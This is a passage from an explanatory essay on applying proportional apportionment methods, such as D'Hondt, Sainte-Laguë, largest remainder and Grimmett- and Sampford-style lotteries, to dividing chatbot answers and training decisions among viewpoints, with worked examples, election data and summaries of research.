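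An explicit threshold, meaning a written minimum of support, reduces the bias among the viewpoints that pass it because their sizes are less unequal. *Seat biases in proportional representation systems with thresholds* (Schwingenschlögl and Pukelsheim, 2006) shows that a threshold $t$ multiplies every seat bias by about $1 - nt$. With five viewpoints above a 5% threshold, the largest one's average gain under D'Hondt falls from 0.64 to 0.48 slots.

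### Why short answers suffer most

Neither bias formula depends on the number of slots, so the largest of five viewpoints gains about 0.64 slots from D'Hondt whether the answer is long or short. In a 150-seat parliament, that gain is 0.4% of the seats, too little to matter much, but in an answer with ten slots it is 6.4% of the space.

The rank formula is meant for more than six slots among five viewpoints, but in this case the average gains can be calculated exactly. If all divisions of support are equally likely, D'Hondt makes all 210 ways of allocating the slots equally likely. The average gains, from the largest viewpoint to the smallest, are then +0.55, +0.10, −0.15, −0.28 and −0.22 slots. The smallest viewpoint loses less than the formula predicts because its average exact share is only 0.24 slots. The largest has 46% of the support on average and receives 55% of the answer.

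Bias also affects how early a viewpoint appears. In *Sequential Apportionments from Stationary Divisor Methods*, Jones, Ohlinger and Wilson (2025) argue that a method that favours large parties gives them seats earlier in the sequence as well as more seats overall. In the 47–27–16–7–3 example, the viewpoint with 7% first appears in fourth place under Adams, seventh under Sainte-Laguë and twelfth under D'Hondt. A long enough answer includes it under all three, so the difference matters mainly to people who ask for a short answer or stop reading early.

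### Unbiased on average, far off in one answer

A rule can be unbiased and still give a badly distorted answer. Suppose four viewpoints have 67, 12, 11 and 10 percent support. The largest has almost exactly two thirds, so its exact share of the slots is close to a whole number whenever the number of slots is a multiple of three.

| Slots | Exact share of largest | D'Hondt | Sainte-Laguë | Largest remainder |
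|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.01 | 3–0–0–0 | 3–0–0–0 | 2–1–0–0 |
| 6 | 4.02 | 5–1–0–0 | 3–1–1–1 | 4–1–1–0 |
| 9 | 6.03 | 6–1–1–1 | 6–1–1–1 | 6–1–1–1 |
| 12 | 8.04 | 9–1–1–1 | 8–2–1–1 | 8–2–1–1 |

With six slots, Sainte-Laguë gives a majority viewpoint with two thirds of the support only half the answer. The three small viewpoints have exact shares of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.60 slots, and each is rounded up to a full slot, which leaves three for the majority. With three slots, the majority gets all of them. These errors nearly cancel over all lengths from one to twelve slots, where the majority gets an average of only 0.06 slots more than its exact share.

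Janson proves a limit on how large the errors can be. Under Sainte-Laguë, no viewpoint ever misses its exact share by more than

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{n-2}{2}\,p$$

For a 67% viewpoint among four, the limit is 1.17 slots, so the six-slot answer, which is off by 1.02, is close to the worst case. Largest remainder is never off by more than 0.75 slots with four viewpoints, so it is the safer of the two unbiased rules when one viewpoint dominates and the answer is short.

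Fairness on average is probably less reassuring for a chatbot than for an electoral system. Parties compete in many districts and elections, so a party that loses from rounding in one may gain in another. But if a thousand people ask a chatbot the same question and request six points, a fixed rule gives all of them the same 3–1–1–1 split. The rounding errors cancel only across different questions or answer lengths, which is little help to someone who asks only one question.

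### Evidence from real elections

Schuster and colleagues checked their results against three sets of data. The set most like a chatbot's answers contains 143 district results from the Swiss canton of Solothurn, each with exactly three parties and 7 to 29 seats. Under largest remainder, the largest party's gap ranged from −0.56 to +0.59 seats, with a median of −0.04. The results for Sainte-Laguë were similar. Under D'Hondt, most of the largest party's gaps were positive and most of the smallest party's were negative. When they applied D'Hondt to US census figures from 1960 to 2000, the most populous state got over two seats more than its exact share of the 435 in the House, and the smaller states lost about half a seat each.

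National results show how these fractions add up. Flis and colleagues compared seats won under D'Hondt with exact shares, counting only votes for parties large enough to compete for seats. The last column is the largest party's gain divided by the number of districts.

| Election | Seats | Districts | Exact share of largest party | Seats won | Gain per district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands 2017 | 150 | 1 | 32.4 | 33 | 0.6 |
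| Czech Republic 2017 | 200 | 14 | 63.2 | 78 | 1.1 |
| Poland 2015 | 460 | 41 | 207.3 | 235 | 0.7 |

The gain per district is similar in all three countries, but the Netherlands has only one district and Poland has 41. In Poland, the bias helped turn 45% of the votes in this comparison into a 51% majority of the seats. The smallest of the five national parties won 16 seats instead of 28. A chatbot that used D'Hondt for thousands of short answers would resemble Poland more than the Netherlands. Each answer would be off by only a fraction of a slot on average, but always in favour of the more popular views.

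Flis and colleagues extended the bias formula to many districts, and it predicted the seats of more than 94% of parties in eight countries to within 1.5% of the national total. They also warn that single-district formulas such as Janson's become accurate too slowly, as the number of seats grows, to be of much use with 3 to 30 seats. Most chatbot answers would fall in that range, so a designer can use the formulas to learn which way a rule is biased, but not to predict a particular answer.

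Northern Ireland uses D'Hondt to share out government departments among parties, a task about as small as dividing a chatbot's answer. After the 2022 election, five of the parties in its 90-member Assembly had 27, 25, 17, 9 and 8 seats. Jones and colleagues describe how the third-largest party got one department by political agreement and D'Hondt assigned the other seven. The five parties ended up with 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0 departments. The party with eight seats had an exact share of 0.7 departments and got none, while the largest had 2.4 and got three. Sainte-Laguë would have given the largest party's third department to the party with eight seats.

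### Reasons for a deliberate tilt

The usual defence of D'Hondt is political. Djukanović reports that it encourages large parties and coalitions, which supposedly increases stability. The German state of Hesse recently tested this argument in court. In 2025 its legislature replaced largest remainder with D'Hondt for local elections. The aim was to keep local councils able to function, according to a hearing record of the state parliament (Hessischer Landtag, 2025). The bill's drafters objected that a party could win its first seat with far fewer votes than a seat normally requires.

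The state's constitutional court struck the change down. It held that favouring certain parties through a systematic distortion violates electoral equality, even if the purpose is a better-functioning council, according to its summary of the ruling, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Staatsgerichtshofs vom 28. Januar 2026* (Staatsgerichtshof Hessen, 2026). In earlier cases, courts had treated the methods as equivalent because each has built-in disadvantages, according to another document of the Hessischer Landtag (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Hessischer Eigensinn* (2026) notes that the ruling also departs from the approach of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

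The stability argument, whatever its merits for councils, doesn't apply to a chatbot, because answering a question involves no budget to pass and no majority to maintain. Viewpoints on a list also can't merge in response to D'Hondt, as parties can. Too many viewpoints may still make an answer hard to read, but a developer can limit their number without giving the largest one extra space.

Two other arguments for favouring large viewpoints do carry over. One is that a majority should look like a majority. Pukelsheim (2016), in *Proportional Representation*, shows that when the number of seats is odd, D'Hondt always gives a party with more than half the votes more than half the seats. D'Hondt is the only divisor method with a fixed rounding point that does so. Suppose four viewpoints have 55%, 16%, 15% and 14% support, and the answer has five points. Sainte-Laguë gives the majority view two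 points and D'Hondt gives it three. A reader who sees two points out of five could easily conclude that most people reject the view.

The other argument is that rounding up exaggerates small viewpoints more than large ones. This was given as a reason for a new allocation method in North Rhine-Westphalia, according to a ruling of the state's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof NRW. Rounding 0.55 seats up to one makes each of the party's votes count 1.82 times as much as it should, while rounding 19.3 up to 20 makes each count only 1.04 times as much. The court still found that the new method violated the parties' right to equal opportunity. In a ten-point answer, a single point makes a view held by 3% of people look like one held by 10%, which is a concern if the view is also poorly supported by evidence. But rounding down to zero also distorts the result, because it gives the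 view's supporters no weight.

There is also a case for favouring small viewpoints, and it is probably stronger for answers than for parliaments. A party's fifth seat carries the same vote as its first, but a reader probably learns less from the fifth bullet point for a higher minimum wage than from the first one for a basic income. Adams' method takes this reasoning to the extreme by giving every viewpoint a slot before any gets a second. In a six-point answer with five viewpoints, it always produces 2–1–1–1–1, whether the largest has 21% of the support or 96%. The reader sees the range of opinion but learns almost nothing about how many people hold each view.

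A designer can also choose a milder tilt, because $r$ can take any value between 0 and 1. Each slot then goes to the viewpoint with the highest value of

$$\frac{\text{support}}{\text{slots so far} + r}$$

Setting $r$ to 0.75 halves D'Hondt's average bias. In the 47–27–16–7–3 example with ten slots, it gives 5–3–1–1–0. Largest remainder gives the same result, but it can drop a viewpoint when the answer gets longer.

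## When could exact shares or a lottery replace rounding?

Rounding is necessary only when an answer consists of a few indivisible pieces. Probabilities can match each viewpoint's share exactly, as under distributional pluralism, and word counts can match it almost exactly. Lists are the main case that needs an apportionment method, though a lottery can instead give every viewpoint its exact share on average.

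### Drawing the leftover slots by lot

The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed such a lottery for the US House of Representatives in *Stochastic Apportionment* (2004). In the running example, the exact shares of the ten slots are 4.7 for A, 2.7 for B, 1.6 for C, 0.7 for D and 0.3 for E. Each viewpoint first gets the whole-number part of its share, which fills seven slots. The lottery then assigns the other three, at most one per viewpoint, and each viewpoint's chance equals the remainder of its share. A, B and D each have a 70% chance of an extra slot, C has 60% and E has 30%.

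Exactly three viewpoints have to win, and five separate coin flips would often produce two or four winners. Grimmett's solution is to lay the remainders end to end in random order, which here makes a line of length 3. Three markers go on the line exactly one unit apart, with the first at a random point in the first unit. A viewpoint gets an extra slot if a marker lands on its stretch. Every stretch is shorter than one unit, so none can catch two markers, and a stretch of length 0.3 catches one 30% of the time. If the order happens to be A to E, there are three possible results:

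| Position of first marker | Extra slots for | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | A, B, D | 5–3–1–1–0 | 40% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | A, C, D | 5–2–2–1–0 | 30% |
| 0.7 to 1 | B, C, E | 4–3–2–0–1 | 30% |

Other orders produce other combinations, but each viewpoint's chance stays the same. Every result is within quota, and E appears in 30% of answers.

This removes seat bias for every viewpoint and every length of answer. It also removes the bonus that D'Hondt gives a large viewpoint when a developer splits its opponents into more positions. *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (Correa, Gölz and colleagues, 2024) points out that merging parties does not change their total expected number of seats.

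A lottery is also less sensitive to small errors in the survey. If one person in the running example switches from A to C, largest remainder moves a whole slot from A to C. The lottery only lowers A's chance of a fifth slot from 70% to 60% and raises C's chance of a second slot by the same amount. Gölz and colleagues note that New York lost a House seat after the 2020 census but would have kept it with 89 more residents. Under a lottery, those residents would have changed the state's expected number of seats by 0.0001.

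Grimmett warns that a lottery can be unfair even if it draws names with chances proportional to the remainders, when it starts again every time a name comes up twice. In the running example, E would appear in 40% of answers instead of 30%, because starting again mostly discards draws that repeat the likelier names.

Drawing each of the ten slots independently, with a 47% chance for A and likewise for the other viewpoints, gives exact shares on average. Gölz and colleagues show that a lottery equivalent to this can be population monotone. But it ignores quota, so A would get four or five slots in only 47% of answers.

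### Which viewpoints win together

Two lotteries can match in every viewpoint's chance of appearing but differ in which viewpoints appear together. In the table above, every answer includes exactly one of D and E. Another lottery might include both in some answers and neither in others. If D and E are two versions of the same objection to A, some readers would not see that objection under the second lottery.

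Correa and colleagues show that Grimmett's method can produce odd results for such groups. In their invented election for 11 seats, 60 of 1,100 voters switch from a left-wing party to right-wing ones. The chance of a left-wing majority then rises from zero to 10%.

A sampling method that Sampford published in 1967 avoids this. For the three leftover slots in the running example, it works as follows:

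1. Draw one viewpoint with chances proportional to the remainders.
2. Draw two more with chances proportional to the odds, which are the remainder divided by one minus the remainder. The odds are 2.33 for a remainder of 0.7 and 0.43 for a remainder of 0.3.
3. Start again if any viewpoint comes up twice.

The odds in the second step exactly cancel the distortion from starting again, so E is back at 30%. The lottery gives 5–3–1–1–0 (the largest remainder result) in 22% of answers, and 5–3–2–0–0 (D'Hondt) and 4–3–2–1–0 (Sainte-Laguë) in 16% each. It therefore matches one of the usual rules more than half the time.

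Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity*, proved a conjecture of Correa and colleagues about this method. If no viewpoint in a group loses any of its exact share and no viewpoint outside the group gains any, the group's chance of getting at least any given number of slots never falls. They also showed that, with seven or more viewpoints, no lottery that respects quota and gives exact average shares can meet a stronger condition. That condition compares a group whose shares rise with another whose shares fall, and lets the remaining viewpoints' shares change freely.

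Lotteries can also drop a viewpoint when an answer gets longer. For example, if four viewpoints have support in the ratio 1:2:1:2, Grimmett's method can give both slots of a two-slot answer to the two small viewpoints. In a three-slot answer, the two large viewpoints have exact shares of 1 and must get a slot each. That leaves one slot for the two small viewpoints, so one of them disappears. Gölz and colleagues solve this with cumulative rounding, which draws the whole order of slots together. It satisfies quota and keeps average shares exact at every length, and it never takes a slot away from a viewpoint as the answer grows.

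No known method combines house monotonicity with Sampford's advantage. Correa and colleagues report that none of the lotteries they studied, including Sampford's, is house monotone. House monotonicity is probably the more important of the two for a chatbot, because groups of bullet points don't compete for a majority.

### What each reader gives up

With a lottery, two people who ask the same question can get different lists, and 70% of readers don't see E. A single answer is also slightly less accurate. Its gaps from the exact shares add up to 2.16 slots on average under any lottery with these chances, compared with 1.8 for largest remainder and 2.0 for D'Hondt and Sainte-Laguë.

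*The Census and the Second Law* (2017) argues against using lotteries to apportion the US House, because an apportionment scheme should find the best assignment for the populations at hand and an average over imagined repetitions is irrelevant. It accepts chance only for exact ties, such as when an odd number of seats must be divided among an even number of equally large states. A chatbot could likewise use a lottery only when viewpoints have equal claims to a slot.

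The objection is weaker for chatbots than for the House, because a chatbot may actually repeat the lottery thousands of times for the same question, whereas a House apportionment lasts ten years. Over 1,000 ten-slot answers, the lottery gives E about 300 of the 10,000 slots, or 3%, while D'Hondt, Sainte-Laguë and largest remainder all give it none. That is a good reason to use a lottery if the aim is to give each viewpoint a fair share of public attention, but a poor one if the aim is to give each reader an accurate picture of opinion.

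Developers would also have to decide when to run the lottery again. Grimmett expects people to see a lottery as fairer if each problem gets a new draw. Within one conversation, redrawing seems more likely to have the opposite effect, since a user who repeats a question and gets a different list may conclude that the chatbot is unreliable. Reusing each user's first draw would prevent this.

Independent draws can leave a viewpoint out for a long time. Gölz and colleagues discuss a proposal to choose 15 of the EU's 27 member states by weighted lottery every five years, with each chosen state sending one commissioner. In a simulation, it took 30 lotteries, or 150 years, to be 99% sure that every state had been chosen at least once. Cumulative rounding links the draws so that each state's running total stays within one seat of its exact share, which guarantees every state a turn within 55 years.

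In the running example, independent draws would leave E out of seven answers in a row about 8% of the time. Cumulative rounding would include E at least once in any seven consecutive answers, but the system would need to keep a count for each question across users. That is easy with a fixed list of viewpoints but hard when people word their questions differently.

### Fairness over many questions

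Proportional methods can also work across different questions, giving each group of people its way on a share of them that roughly matches the group's size. Peters suggests this for the raters who train a model. In the emoji example from the opening section, the 40% minority would get its way on about 40% of prompts.

Peters's suggested method is Phragmén's rule, which dates from 1894. It gives more influence to people who have approved of few earlier decisions. One way to run it is to treat each decision as one unit of debt for its supporters to share, and to choose the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest debt each. With 60 opponents of emojis and 40 fans, the first five prompts go like this:

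| Prompt | Debt per opponent if no emojis | Debt per fan if emojis | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/60 = 0.017 | 1/40 = 0.025 | No emojis |
| 2 | 2/60 = 0.033 | 1/40 = 0.025 | Emojis |
| 3 | 2/60 = 0.033 | 2/40 = 0.050 | No emojis |
| 4 | 3/60 = 0.050 | 2/40 = 0.050 | Tie; no emojis |
| 5 | 4/60 = 0.067 | 2/40 = 0.050 | Emojis |

The split is three to two. When raters fall into fixed camps like these, the rule is equivalent to D'Hondt with each prompt as a slot, because the camp with the lowest debt per supporter also has the highest D'Hondt quotient. D'Hondt's bias matters little here because it amounts to a fraction of a slot, which is negligible over thousands of prompts.

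The rule also works when the camps change from prompt to prompt. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) shows that if 30% of voters have an option they all approve of in every round, at least one of them approves of the outcome in at least 30% of rounds. The paper also tests proportional rules on data from the Moral Machine, a website where millions of people judged dilemmas about self-driving car crashes, by having models of individual participants vote on new dilemmas. In what Peters calls preliminary evidence, proportional rules led to decisions that reflected several outlooks, while rules based on the Borda count, which awards points by rank, followed the majority.

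Such rules count every decision equally. A minority could therefore get its 40% mostly on prompts it cares little about, such as those about emojis, and still lose on the political questions that matter to it.

Researchers call this setting temporal voting, and work from 2026 shows that much depends on knowing the future. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example in which half of a model's annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Choosing the most popular response each time gives the first group its preferred response on every prompt. Over twelve prompts, a proportional sequence would give the groups their preferred responses six, four and two times, respectively.

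Annotators usually rank responses without marking which ones they find acceptable. Hazon and colleagues therefore look for sequences that are fair wherever the line for acceptability falls. If the line is at the same rank for everyone and every prompt, a rule can guarantee proportional representation even to groups that agree on only some prompts, but it needs all the rankings in advance. If the line can differ between people and prompts, no rule can guarantee every large enough group even one acceptable outcome.

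The first guarantee could help in training, where developers can collect all the rankings before choosing responses. It doesn't help a deployed chatbot, which has to answer each question before it receives the next.

Proportionality can also reduce the total number of people who approve of the outcomes. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) defines this loss and gives bounds on its size. According to *Online Temporal Voting* (2026), it is still an open question whether a proportional rule in this setting can also remove every incentive to vote dishonestly.

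### Letting models vote on the next word

Peters would also use Phragmén's rule to merge several language models into one. Each model approves every token to which it gives more than some minimum probability. The rule picks one approved token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats for the next token. A committee drafting a compromise document could use one model for each member and weight the models however it chose.

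As the opening section described, a model with little weight keeps losing mid-sentence. Phragmén's rule would eventually compensate it, but the compensation might be a few tokens in the middle of another model's argument. Another problem, according to Peters, is that each model's vote depends on the text so far. After hundreds of words without emojis, a model instructed to add them might stop voting for them to keep the style consistent.

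Cost is another obstacle, because running several models costs at least that many times as much as running one. Commercial interfaces may also require resending the whole text for every token. Peters doesn't report a prototype, so the size of these problems is unknown. In a simpler design, a program would assign each slot to a viewpoint and one model would write the whole point, which avoids votes in the middle of a sentence.

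### Proportional methods in training

Ordinary training has a built-in voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under ideal conditions the usual reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is how often people prefer an answer to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking favours answers that few people dislike over answers with many devoted supporters.

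Suppose 100 raters rank three answers. Of these, 45 rank them P, Q, R, another 35 rank them Q, R, P, and the other 20 rank them R, Q, P. Q has the highest Borda score, although P is the most common first choice. A model trained only to maximise the reward would always give Q.

A system can match the shares exactly by picking a rater at random and giving that person's favourite answer, so that P, Q and R appear 45%, 35% and 20% of the time. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship. In the usual training data, people only compare answers in pairs. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that no algorithm can reproduce random dictatorship from such data, because two populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons.

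Kim and colleagues therefore estimate the most support each answer could have. Everyone whose favourite is P prefers it to both Q and R, so P can't have more first-choice support than it gets in its worst comparison. They set each answer's probability in proportion to this upper limit:

$$\pi(y_i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j},\qquad u_i=\min_{y\ne y_i}P(y_i\succ y)$$

Here $P(y_i\succ y)$ is the share of raters who prefer answer $y_i$ to answer $y$. In the example, the limits are 45%, 55% and 20%. They add up to 120%, so dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 37.5%, 45.8% and 16.7%. These are much closer to the raters' first choices than always giving Q, but Q is still more likely than P.

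Kim and colleagues prove that their method meets four conditions:

- Raising an answer in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- If everyone prefers one answer to another, the method favours it.
- Each answer gets at least a certain fraction of its proportional share.
- A group that misreports its preferences can gain only a limited amount, which depends on its size.

The fraction in the third condition varies with the data. With ten possible answers, no algorithm based on pairwise comparisons can guarantee more than a fifth of the proportional share in every case.

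The experiments compare the method with standard training. The win rate is how often evaluators prefer the result to a baseline. The last column shows the probability of the answer that fares worst, divided by that answer's proportional share, so 1 would be perfect.

| Test | Method | Win rate | Worst-off answer's fraction of its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film choices | Proportional | 0.60 | 0.49 |
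| | Human feedback training | 0.78 | 0 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | Proportional | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Writing style | Proportional | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| | Direct preference optimization | 0.85 | 0.38 |

The film test used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, but no language model. The tests on colours, expertise and style used a small model with 3 billion parameters and no human raters. The colour preferences were simulated, and GPT-4.1 made the comparisons for expertise and style. Direct preference optimization is a common method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

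The results are encouraging, but even with the proportional method, one colour appeared at only 9% of its proper rate. The win rate fell sharply in the first two tests, partly because a method that sometimes gives minority answers will, by definition, please the average evaluator less often.

In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) look for proportionality without a lottery. They study fixed rules that rank items by a weighted sum of their features. Each person has preferred weights, and the usual way to combine these is to average them. If 60% of people want exactly the opposite of what 40% want, the average produces the same rankings as the majority's weights, and these never agree with the minority.

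Baharav and colleagues instead choose the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's arrows. In this example, it lies 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 degrees from the minority's. When items are spread evenly in all directions, two rules that differ by an angle $\theta$ agree on a fraction $1-\theta/180°$ of pairs, so the majority agrees with 60% of the comparisons and the minority with 40%. They prove that, under the same assumption, everyone gets at least a proportional share of agreement in the long run. This guarantee is modest for minorities, since a random ranking would agree with everyone on half of all pairs.

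In three real datasets, people's preferences were so similar that every method passed the test. The new method outperformed the ordinary average only after Baharav and colleagues selected subsets with more disagreement. A rule that could adjust to each batch of items did even better.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested a much simpler change, keeping disagreement in the training data. They collected ratings of chatbot responses from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for taking majority votes, 0.146 for using one rater per response and 0.039 for using only responses on which all raters agreed.

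Keeping every rating also gives a model more data, which could explain part of the difference. But averaging the ratings did almost as well, at −0.229, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain all of it. The experiment shows that minority ratings can contain useful information, but Ali and colleagues measured toxicity rather than the mix of viewpoints, so we can't conclude that the models expressed minority views in proportion.

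### When the weights are degrees of belief

Philosophers have proposed a similar lottery for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. In proportional-chances voting, each theory's imagined representatives get votes in proportion to the person's degree of belief in it, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This prevents a theory with 60% of the person's belief from deciding every question, which would happen under majority rule. Representatives of a theory with 40% can also bargain, giving up votes on one question in return for votes on another that their theory treats as more important.

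A lottery weighted by degrees of belief in different theories uses the same arithmetic as random dictatorship, but the justification is different. When the weights are numbers of people, a lottery gives each person an equal chance of having their view stated. Degrees of belief belong to a single decision-maker, and theories aren't owed a chance to be followed. Someone who is 90% sure that an action is wrong has an obvious reason to reject a lottery that gives them a 10% chance of doing it.

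On questions of fact, a model can state its confidence in every answer, which requires neither rounding nor chance. If it is 97% confident of a claim, denying the claim in 3% of its answers would mislead people.

The choice is harder for moral questions, where the weights could reflect either how many people hold an ethical framework or how likely it is to be right. Peters suggests letting models built on different frameworks vote on an AI agent's decisions, but says only that choosing the weights involves difficult questions.

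## How can slots be shared out when viewpoints overlap?

Under D'Hondt or Sainte-Laguë, each voter picks one party and each seat belongs to one party, but a statement can fit more than one viewpoint. For example, "Pay people an income while they retrain" could please both supporters of job training and supporters of a basic income, so it is unclear whose slot it fills. People also agree with several statements at once, so the levels of support for ten bullet points can easily add up to 400%.

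There are two main ways to deal with overlapping viewpoints. One keeps a fixed list of viewpoints and lets a single text use up part of a slot for each viewpoint it serves. The other requires that every large enough group of like-minded people agrees with at least one of the chosen statements, so it needs no list of viewpoints.

### Search results as seats

The first approach comes from search engines. Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, treat each place in a list of search results as a seat, each aspect of the query as a party, and the aspect's popularity as the party's votes. If 90% of the documents matching "java" are about the programming language and 10% are about the island, a list of ten results should have nine about the language and one about the island.

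Dang (2014), in *A Proportionality-based Approach to Search Result Diversification*, gives two reasons for showing nine results on one aspect. If a query has more than ten aspects, a list that ignores popularity could miss the one most users care about. And people who search "java" for the programming language want different things, such as tutorials or a comparison with C++, so the nine results need not repeat each other. The second reason partly addresses the worry that readers learn little from a fifth bullet point on the same side. The first applies less well to opinions, because someone who asks how to reduce inequality may want to see every side, while someone who types "java" usually wants only one meaning.

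Dang and Croft's simpler method, PM-1, assigns each document to the aspect it matches best. It then fills the list from the top using the Sainte-Laguë method, which gives each slot to the aspect with the highest quotient. An aspect's quotient is its popularity divided by one more than twice the number of slots it already has. The winning aspect's best remaining document fills the slot. PM-1's weakness is that a document covering two aspects well counts for only one of them.

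### Filling part of a slot

PM-2 removes this restriction. It starts with the same quotients $q_i$ and again finds the aspect $i^*$ with the highest one. But it then chooses the document $d$ with the highest value of

$$\lambda\, q_{i^*} P(d\mid i^*) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{i\neq i^*} q_i P(d\mid i)$$

where $P(d\mid i)$ is an estimate of how relevant the document is to aspect $i$. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, only relevance to the winning aspect matters, and lower values favour documents that also serve other aspects, especially those with high quotients. PM-2 then divides the slot among the aspects in proportion to the document's relevance to each:

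$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + \frac{P(d\mid i)}{\sum_j P(d\mid j)}$$

Suppose 50% of people want a higher minimum wage, 30% want job training and 20% want a basic income, and a program has four statements to choose from:

| Statement | Relevance to wage | Relevance to training | Relevance to basic income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the minimum wage for trainees | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
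| Subsidise job training | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pay every adult a basic income | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, PM-2 fills three slots like this:

| Slot | Quotients (wage, training, basic income) | Highest | Statement chosen | Slots used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 30, 20 | Wage | Raise the minimum wage for trainees | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 2 | 25, 15, 20 | Wage | Raise the minimum wage | 1.5, 0.5, 0 |
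| 3 | 12.5, 15, 20 | Basic income | Pay every adult a basic income | 1.5, 0.5, 1 |

The statement about trainees wins the first round with a score of 24, against 22.5 for the plain statement about the minimum wage, because it also serves the second most popular viewpoint. The trainee statement uses up only half a slot of the wage viewpoint's share, so that viewpoint comes first again in the next round. PM-1 would instead have chosen one statement for each viewpoint and left out the shared one. If $\lambda$ had been above about 0.55, however, the plain statement would have won the first slot.

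Overlap also changes how to measure proportionality. Dang and Croft considered the Gallagher index but decided that it penalises over-representation too heavily for their purpose. In a parliament, one party can gain an extra seat only by taking it from another, but when a document serves two aspects, one aspect can exceed its share while the other still gets its full share. Their own measure therefore counts only shortfalls and irrelevant documents. It averages the results over every list length, so a list must be proportional from the top down to score highly.

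### What the search tests found

Dang and Croft tested both methods using 98 queries from a public search competition and a collection of about 50 million web pages. A standard search engine found 50 documents for each query, and each method reordered them. The two rival methods were MMR, which avoids documents similar to those already chosen, and xQuAD, which gives less weight to aspects that earlier documents have covered. The first two columns of results show proportionality, where 1 is perfect. The last two show α-NDCG, a common measure that rewards relevant documents near the top and gives less credit for repetition.

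| Method | Proportionality, aspects written by people | Proportionality, aspects from search suggestions | α-NDCG, 2009 queries | α-NDCG, 2010 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.298 | 0.324 |
| MMR | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.296 | 0.335 |
| xQuAD | 0.453 | 0.424 | 0.330 | 0.407 |
| PM-1 | 0.446 | 0.407 | 0.308 | 0.432 |
| PM-2 | 0.477 | 0.470 | 0.347 | 0.455 |

PM-2 came first in every column, including those for a measure that rival methods are designed to maximise. But these tests treated all aspects of a query as equally popular, because the competition had no popularity figures. With equal support, Sainte-Laguë gives each aspect a slot in turn, as any divisor method would. The results therefore support taking turns and sharing slots, but the tests did not cover unequal shares such as 90% and 10%.

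A further test on 77 queries did use unequal weights, which came from automatically generated clusters of related searches. PM-2 scored 0.370, barely above the original order at 0.367, and PM-1 scored highest at 0.394. Many clusters were unclear or didn't match the official aspects, so poor aspects may explain the result better than the weights.

The methods also did badly when the documents covered few of the aspects. For the 39 queries where the 50 documents covered fewer than half of the aspects, PM-2 lowered the proportionality score in 41% of cases and raised it in only 23%. It sometimes awarded a place to an aspect that had no relevant documents and then filled the place with an irrelevant one. Similarly, if the rule awards a third slot to a viewpoint with only two good arguments, a chatbot may pad the answer or invent an argument.

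PM-2 can also leave out less popular aspects. Sarwar, Addanki and colleagues (2020) point out in *Search Result Diversification with Guarantee of Topic Proportionality* that it doesn't guarantee proportionality. They ran it on 147 queries, using topics that a program had extracted from the documents. The top 20 results covered 54.5% of the official aspects on average, slightly less than the 55.1% covered in the original order. PM-2 had covered more aspects than the original order in Dang and Croft's tests, which used aspects written by people, so the quality of the topic list seems to matter a lot.

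Sarwar and colleagues instead look for the most relevant set of documents that gives every topic at least its share. Finding the best set exactly is too slow, so they let the solution include fractions of documents and use each fraction as that document's chance of selection. PM-2 then puts the selected documents in order. This combination raised coverage to 60.3%. As with the lotteries for leftover slots, the shares are only correct on average. The program also draws each document independently, so the number of documents varies. Grimmett's evenly spaced markers prevent this variation.

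### What a group of people can claim

All these methods need a list of viewpoints and a measure of each one's support. The second approach instead starts from people and the statements they agree with. Its main idea, justified representation, comes from research on electing committees. If a group makes up at least $\ell/k$ of the people and its members agree enough, it has a claim to $\ell$ of the $k$ slots. With ten slots, a like-minded group making up 30% of the people can claim three.

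The claim equals the group's exact share rounded down. A group of 37% has an exact share of 3.7 slots, so it can claim three. When each person supports only one viewpoint, this is the lower half of the quota requirement. D'Hondt always meets it, but Sainte-Laguë can miss it, as with the 82% majority in an earlier example.

Versions of the idea differ in how much the group must agree on and in what it gets:

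| Version | What all members must agree with | What the group gets |
|---|---|---|
| Justified representation (for $\ell = 1$) | One statement | At least one member agrees with a chosen statement |
| Proportional justified representation (PJR) | $\ell$ statements | At least $\ell$ chosen statements each have some member's agreement |
| Extended justified representation | $\ell$ statements | At least one member agrees with $\ell$ chosen statements |
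| PJR+ | One statement that is missing from the list | The same as PJR |

The guarantee for repeated decisions in the previous section, that at least one member of a 30% group approves of 30% of the outcomes, is a form of extended justified representation.

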